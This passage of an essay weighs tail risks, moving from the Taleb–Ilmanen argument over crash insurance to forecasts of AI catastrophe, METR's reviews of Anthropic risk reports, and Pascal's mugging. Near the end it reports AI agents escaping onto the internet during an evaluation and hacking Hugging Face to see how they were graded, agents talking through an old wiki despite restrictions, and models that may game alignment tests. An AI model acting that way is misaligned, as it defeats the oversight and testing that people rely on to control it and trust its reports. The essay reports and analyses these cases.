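Ilmanen replies that he never recommended selling insurance. He had concluded that selling it both earns positive long-run returns and tends to bring sharp losses in bad times. He was surprised that Taleb didn't make more of the second point, since he considers the payoff in bad times the real benefit of owning options. In his view, standard theory predicts the sellers' profits, because investors should demand higher returns from anything that loses money when they can least afford it. He describes Taleb's own position as plausible speculation supported by anecdotes.

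Ilmanen's survey is good evidence that sellers of commonly traded protection have made money. Taleb is right that this evidence doesn't extend to events that have happened once or never in the data. But neither the survey nor his objection to it supports his own claim about the rarest events.

### Why anyone would sell too cheaply

Taleb's 2004 paper *Bleed or Blowup?* proposes a psychological reason why sellers might undercharge for rare losses without learning to charge more. According to Macroresilience (2010), the paper concludes that investors prefer negatively skewed bets, the kind that tail sellers make. The buyer of remote options "bleeds" a little money most weeks, which is unpleasant, while the seller enjoys a steady income until the blowup. Ilmanen points out that if most investors felt this way, many options would be permanently too cheap.

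Most research on choices between gambles had found the opposite. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the finance professor Nicholas Barberis gives the standard example. People typically prefer a 0.001 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, but they would also rather pay $5 than face a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. In both cases they act as if the rare event were more likely than it is.

An experiment suggests how both could be right. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds and payoffs. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced, before choosing one to play for real money. Three of the six problems involved long shots:

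| Choice | Chose the long shot after reading the odds | Chose the long shot after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points, or a certain gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 points, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first row is closest to tail selling. On average, the gamble is slightly worse than the certain loss. Twice as many students took it when they had learned about it from experience.

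The main reason is that small samples often miss rare events, which also makes clean track records misleading. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the second problem, 18 of the 25 who sampled never saw the 32. Some psychologists have argued that this sampling error explains the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013) set out to challenge that view in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, and Barberis also thinks sampling error is only part of the explanation. A longer price history would correct a sampling error, but not a habit of neglecting rare events that people have already seen.

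The more recent *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions* offers a simpler explanation, based on seven studies. It reports that people learning from experience tend to choose whichever option wins most of the direct comparisons. A bet with frequent small gains usually wins most of them, so people appear to like negative skew. By changing which option won more often, the researchers could produce a preference for either positive or negative skew. They also found signs of an underlying taste for long shots. Choosing the frequent winner is the mistake Taleb's colleagues made at the meeting.

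Option traders don't quite fit into either group of students. Barberis points out that investors can see that a remote option's payoff resembles a lottery ticket's without ever trading one, so they may treat it as a described gamble and pay too much. He cites the apparent overpricing of such options as evidence. But few people before 2008 thought a severe financial crisis was at all likely, and he suggests this was because they couldn't easily recall one that had followed similar conditions.

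Evidence from poker supports the claim that people like long shots when they know the odds. *Skewness Preferences* (2024) analyses about 4.45 million choices by online players between a safe option and a risky one, and finds a strong preference for positive skew, including among experienced players. Taleb would not accept this as a test of his claim, because he objects in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* that the payoffs in psychology experiments are unlike people's natural exposure to extreme events. A poker player knows the largest possible loss, and the students in Haifa were playing for at most 64 cents.

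Macroresilience reconciles the two findings with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People ignore an event while they consider it impossible, then give it too much weight once they accept that it could happen. That would explain why the price of protection jumps so sharply in a crisis. The 7 Circles makes a similar point about insurance, which is expensive for things people can picture, like a house fire. On this view, an event is cheap to bet on because nobody is thinking about it, and its rarity matters only indirectly. That is more plausible than Taleb's rule but harder to test, since if an option has a quoted price, somebody has already thought of the event.

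Banks that expect a government rescue can also undercharge even when they judge the risk correctly. If taxpayers will absorb 40% of the losses, protection with an average payout of $1 is profitable to sell at 70 cents. Macroresilience notes that most of the blowups in Taleb's stories happened in bonds and loans, where banks do much of the trading, and suspects that incentives mattered more than irrationality. David Merkel, a former bond manager who commented on the post, thought that ordinary investors dislike negative skew but accept it for a higher yield, and that Wall Street designs products to exploit this.

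### What crash protection has cost

Burnside and colleagues also insured an investment in large American stocks by buying options every month that covered any fall from the current price. Between February 1987 and April 2009, this lowered the average return from 6.9% a year above the safe interest rate to 4.8% below it. The options therefore cost about 11.7 percentage points a year more than they paid out, even though the period includes the stock market crashes of October 1987 and October 2008.

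This answers Taleb's complaint about leaving out 1987, but only for the kind of option he already considered expensive. Most of the premium went toward protection against ordinary dips. A buyer insuring only against a crash would have chosen options that start to pay out after a much larger fall, and the average return on those depends on one or two months in the whole period.

Both sides of the argument have money at stake. Taleb signed his letter from Universa Investments, a firm that sells protection against crashes. Ilmanen was a principal at AQR Capital Management, according to *Smart Investing in an Environment of Low Expected Returns*, a 2016 interview with him in an investment journal. AQR is a much larger manager that offers institutions other ways to reduce their risk. The Currency reports that Taleb later accused AQR of issuing "flawed reports".

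Protection may be worth buying even without Taleb's third claim. A portfolio that gains 8% in 39 years out of 40 and loses 50% in the other multiplies the investor's money about 10.1 times over the 40 years. For insurance that pays 40% of the portfolio in the crash year, a fair premium is 1% a year. At that price, the insurance leaves the average annual return unchanged but raises the final multiple to 12.5, because the investor has more money left to compound after the crash. Even at 1.5%, which is 50% above the fair price, the investor finishes slightly ahead, with 10.3 times the original money. At 2% the multiple falls to 8.5, which is worse than going uninsured.

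## Weighing a small chance of AI catastrophe

The owner of a share portfolio can compare the price of crash protection with its average payout. No such market exists for an AI catastrophe, and nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction, so a government that worries about it has to lower the odds directly, for example by funding safety research or slowing development. Somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 500 and somebody who puts it at 1 in 5 can both truthfully say that AI will probably be fine, because that claim describes only the most likely outcome.

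Suppose an AI disaster would cost the world ten years of economic output, and a slowdown would halve the chance of it at a cost of 3% of one year's output. These figures are invented. If the chance of disaster is 2%, the slowdown removes one percentage point of risk. One percent of ten years' output is 10% of one year's, so the slowdown is worth more than three times its cost. Changing the probability tenfold in either direction gives:

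| Chance of disaster | Average loss avoided (share of one year's output) | Net of the 3% cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | −2% |
| 2% | 10% | +7% |
| 20% | 100% | +97% |

AI probably turns out fine in all three rows. If a precaution costs C and reduces the probability p of losing L by a fraction r, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when p > C/(rL). Here that threshold is 0.03/(0.5 × 10), or 0.6%.

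The share of the risk that a slowdown removes matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If the slowdown removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 3%. If it let less careful developers take the lead and so made disaster more likely, no value of p would justify it. Somebody who thinks the risk is 20% can therefore reasonably oppose a particular proposal for reducing it. But extinction is the plainest case of ruin, which is a reason to give up somewhat more to prevent it than these averages suggest.

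### Taleb against the superforecasters

Forecasters with good records are the obvious people to ask for the probability. Tetlock and his colleagues found many of them through tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, and called the best ones superforecasters. In 2022, Taleb and several co-authors attacked this research programme as a "masquerade". They argued that skill at yes-or-no questions is little help in judging the size of losses that have fat tails.

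Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the programme was never meant to measure the tails. Its sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and chose questions about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

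Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may fade towards nothing as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested how far it extends. Part of the difficulty is that the usual error measure, the Brier score, barely separates one small probability from another. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When a rare event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. Those scores are almost identical, although the two forecasts can lead to opposite decisions about a precaution. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for such questions, because it gives a heavy penalty to anybody who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened. But the penalty can be applied only after the event, and nobody would survive an extinction to apply it.

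Tetlock and colleagues' main counterargument is that precaution depends on probabilities even when nobody states them. Taleb's group accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and limits its case for precaution to dangers that can multiply through a whole system. Deciding whether a danger belongs in that class requires judging what is likely. Tetlock's group argues that without some way to discard implausible stories, anyone with a frightening enough scenario could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

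They also separate a forecaster's accuracy from a policymaker's choice of when to sound the alarm. In their rough illustration, a policymaker who wants to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 31% with ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% of real threats raises those rates to 90% and 96%. So even on questions that suit superforecasters, their advantage nearly disappears when the policymaker wants to catch almost every threat. That helps explain why Taleb, who cares mostly about the worst cases, sees so little value in their skill.

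For AI, the answer depends on which disaster is being forecast. Taleb accepts that some real outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether a single patient survives for a given period. Human extinction is close to a yes-or-no outcome. Its death toll is limited to the number of people alive, so once someone has decided how bad it would be, the remaining uncertainty is about its probability. The programme's critics therefore can't object that probability is the wrong quantity to estimate, though they can still doubt that anybody is good at estimating it.

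Taleb's criticism applies much better to lesser disasters. An AI-assisted cyberattack might cost a million dollars or a trillion, so a forecast that gives a 5% chance of "a serious AI incident" is nearly useless for deciding how much to spend on preventing one. Forecasters can partly fix this by giving separate probabilities for several sizes of loss. Taleb points out that exactly reproducing an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets, but a policymaker can set a budget with far fewer.

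### What the forecasts say

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics forecast the chances of catastrophe and human extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%.

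These figures can be used to test Taleb's point about size. Multiplying the specialists' 20% by the minimum loss, a tenth of humanity, gives an average loss of 2% of humanity. But if 6 of those 20 percentage points are for extinction, the average is at least 6% + (14% × 10%), or 7.4%. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 1.8% instead of 0.9%. For both groups, treating every catastrophe as the minimum loss misses at least half the expected deaths. This is only a rough calculation, because a group's median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people.

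In the tournament's full report, the median specialist gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The importance of this eightfold gap depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose, very conservatively, that extinction is as bad as losing 50 years of output. A measure that halves the risk for 3% of a year's output is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 0.12%, so both groups should want it. If the measure costs half a year's output, the threshold rises to 2%, and only the specialists should want it.

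Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, more so on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

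Results since then have not shown which group forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Even if one group had clearly done better on those questions, it might not have been any better at forecasting extinction by 2100.

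Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

A few very high answers pull the mean up, as the long survivors did in Gould's case. Ten invented answers of 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 74% have the same median (5%) and mean (14.4%) as the survey, but removing the 74 lowers the mean to 7.8%. The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. It would stay at 5% if the 74 became 99, which is useful if that answer is careless but a drawback if the person who gave it knows something the others don't.

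The mean is the better figure for working out an average loss. Someone who thinks each of the ten respondents is equally likely to have the right probability should use 14.4%, the average of their answers. Few people would trust every respondent equally, though, and the most worried researchers may also be the most likely to answer a survey about AI risk. Discussing experiments on the fear of rare diseases, Taleb also points out that people don't necessarily separate how likely something is from how bad it would be. A researcher's "10%" may therefore partly express the severity of the outcome.

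These forecasts are also several years old, and some prominent people now sound much more alarmed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for AI companies to "pace the frontier". *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) traces this call to a concern that safety efforts are not keeping up with what AI can do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes researchers and industry leaders who think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. At the other extreme, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

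Neither "urgent enough" nor "zero concerns" is a number that can go into the formula. But urgency would still affect the decision, because it would leave little time to wait for better evidence.

### Safety records for changing models

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these forecasts describe, but that record proves little. It is like a series of draws from Taleb's urn, whose contents somebody may be changing during the draws. If the models released so far were too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever they were trained to do, they would have a clean record whether or not the methods for making them safe worked. The record would then be no evidence about those methods, or about what happens when they are used on a stronger model.

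A review of Anthropic's safety claims suggests that this is close to the actual position. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

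The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also given weight to the models' limited capabilities. Limited capabilities can be a good reason to think today's models are safe, but that reason stops applying once models become capable enough.

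Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, experience with earlier models is least useful when the company most needs it. An investor would face the same problem in relying on the past returns of a fund that had since quietly multiplied its bets.

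According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

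A record's value as evidence also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a problem. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its automated screening and therefore revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. The absence of alarms during those months was weaker evidence than it had seemed. The post also reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

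Smaller failures have already happened. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository.

Incidents like these could help to estimate how often larger ones happen if the same process produced both. Suppose AI incidents costing at least $1 million happened 100 times a year and followed the Pareto tail with an index of 1.16. Each tenfold increase in size would make them about 14 times rarer, so incidents costing at least $1 billion would happen roughly once in 30 years. But the pattern may break between incidents that people can stop and a loss of control that they can't. In that case, counting the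 smaller incidents would help little in estimating the chance of the worst.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable history, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its probability. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and there is no good way to check whether their judgement about such an event is reliable.

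The disagreement between the tournament's two groups supports them. A government that bases an expensive restriction on the specialists' 3% needs a reason for rejecting the superforecasters' 0.38%, and neither the discussion nor the questions resolved so far provides one. Cotra, who takes the risk seriously, also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on it, even over months. She notes that companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

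Tetlock and colleagues' reply to Taleb also applies here. Refusing to name a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. In the first example, a government that understands the costs and benefits but rejects the slowdown is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 0.6%. It has no more evidence for this than its critics have for a higher chance. Working backwards from a decision to the probability that would justify it does at least show what each side would have to believe.

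Kapoor and Narayanan partly avoid the problem by favouring policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. If better computer security costs 3% of a year's output but prevents ordinary cyberattacks that would have cost 4%, it is worth buying even if the probability of catastrophe is zero. Governments should buy such measures first. They need to rely on the unreliable probabilities only when considering a precaution that would waste money if the risk were tiny, such as a long halt to development.

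### Pascal's mugging

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet on average. Likewise, if L has no limit, the threshold C/(rL) shrinks towards zero as L grows, and any precaution against any imaginable catastrophe becomes worthwhile.

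One reply is that the published forecasts for AI risk are far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people routinely take precautions against risks of that size. Anyone who calls AI risk a Pascal's mugging is therefore assuming that the forecasts are too high by a very large factor, and needs to defend that assumption with evidence.

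The objection is stronger when the precaution makes only a tiny difference. A 1% risk is substantial, but the case for a project that lowers it by a billionth of a percentage point still depends on multiplying a minute number by a vast one. Whether the project looks worthwhile then depends largely on what counts as a loss. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. Counting 10 quadrillion possible future people as well raises that to 10 million, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

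With stakes that large, even unlikely side effects of the precaution matter. Delaying AI might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped an extinction-level pandemic. If the chance of that is two in a billion, the project that would have saved 10 million lives on average would instead lose 10 million. Nobody can measure either probability to within one in a billion, so nobody can calculate whether the project does more good than harm. A precaution that cuts the risk by a whole percentage point does not have this problem, because its side effects would have to be millions of times more likely to cancel the benefit.
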